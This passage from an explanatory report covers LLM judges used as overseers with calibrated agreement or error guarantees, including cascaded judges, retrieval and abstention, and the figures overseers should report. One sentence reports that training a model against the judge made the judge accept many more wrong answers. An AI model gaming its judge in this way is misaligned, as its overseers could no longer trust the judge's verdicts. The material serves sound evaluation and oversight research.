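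Jung and colleagues also save money by starting with a cheap judge and passing a comparison to a stronger one only if the cheap judge's confidence is low. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, their three judges decided 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the method's 90% guarantee. GPT-4 with a threshold chosen from the observed disagreement alone decided 57.7% but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the three judges decided 63.2%. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, so current models would probably decide more.

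This method guarantees agreement with people, not correctness. If the people who labelled the calibration set overlooked study C, a judge that also overlooks it will count as reliable.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the idea to factual answers, with reference answers in place of preferences. A judge that is unsure searches the web and tries again, and abstains if it is still unsure. These are the shares of answers that one judge, Qwen3-14B, could decide on two sets of questions:

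| Highest error allowed among verdicts | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

At the 20% error target on HotpotQA, searching raised coverage from 35% to 86% for answers written by a small model, Qwen3-8B. Coverage fell to 53% when the larger Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers. The observed error stayed at or below the target in every setting. However, the formal guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, while the main results use the best of many threshold pairs tried on the calibration data. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

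Related methods for comparing two responses include *SCOPE* (2026) and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026). *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating such guarantees as proof of correctness.

An overseer's error target can mislead because it counts accepts and rejects together. The hospital's original judge is wrong on 12% of its verdicts, so it would meet a 15% target with full coverage while accepting 40% of the bad tables. The hospital should set the target for accepted tables alone.

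The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues found that their guarantees still held when the new responses came from different models. Training a model against the judge is a harder test. In Zhou's experiment, it made the judge accept many more wrong answers, so a threshold set beforehand would no longer have been safe.

### Figures to report

Anyone who publishes results for an overseer should give these figures:

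- The number of test outputs, the number that violate the specification, who labelled them and where the violations came from. After Bhardwaj and colleagues had repaired their checks, the checks accepted none of 209 planted defects. When the researchers froze the checks and planted defects of a new kind, the false accept rate was 23.3%.
- The false accept and false reject rates, with the counts behind them, and a separate false accept rate for on-topic violations.
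- Verdict coverage for violating and for compliant outputs, and whether unknowns counted as rejects, went to review or dropped out of the calculation.
- The share of accepted outputs that violate, together with the share of violating outputs in the test. Anyone whose outputs are better or worse can then recalculate it.
- Requirement coverage, listing which requirements code settles, which a judge settles and which nobody checks.
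- For overseers that combine checks, the share of violations that each check accepts alone and the share that all of them accept.
- For a guaranteed error rate, the target, the confidence level, the size of the calibration set and the system whose outputs it contains.
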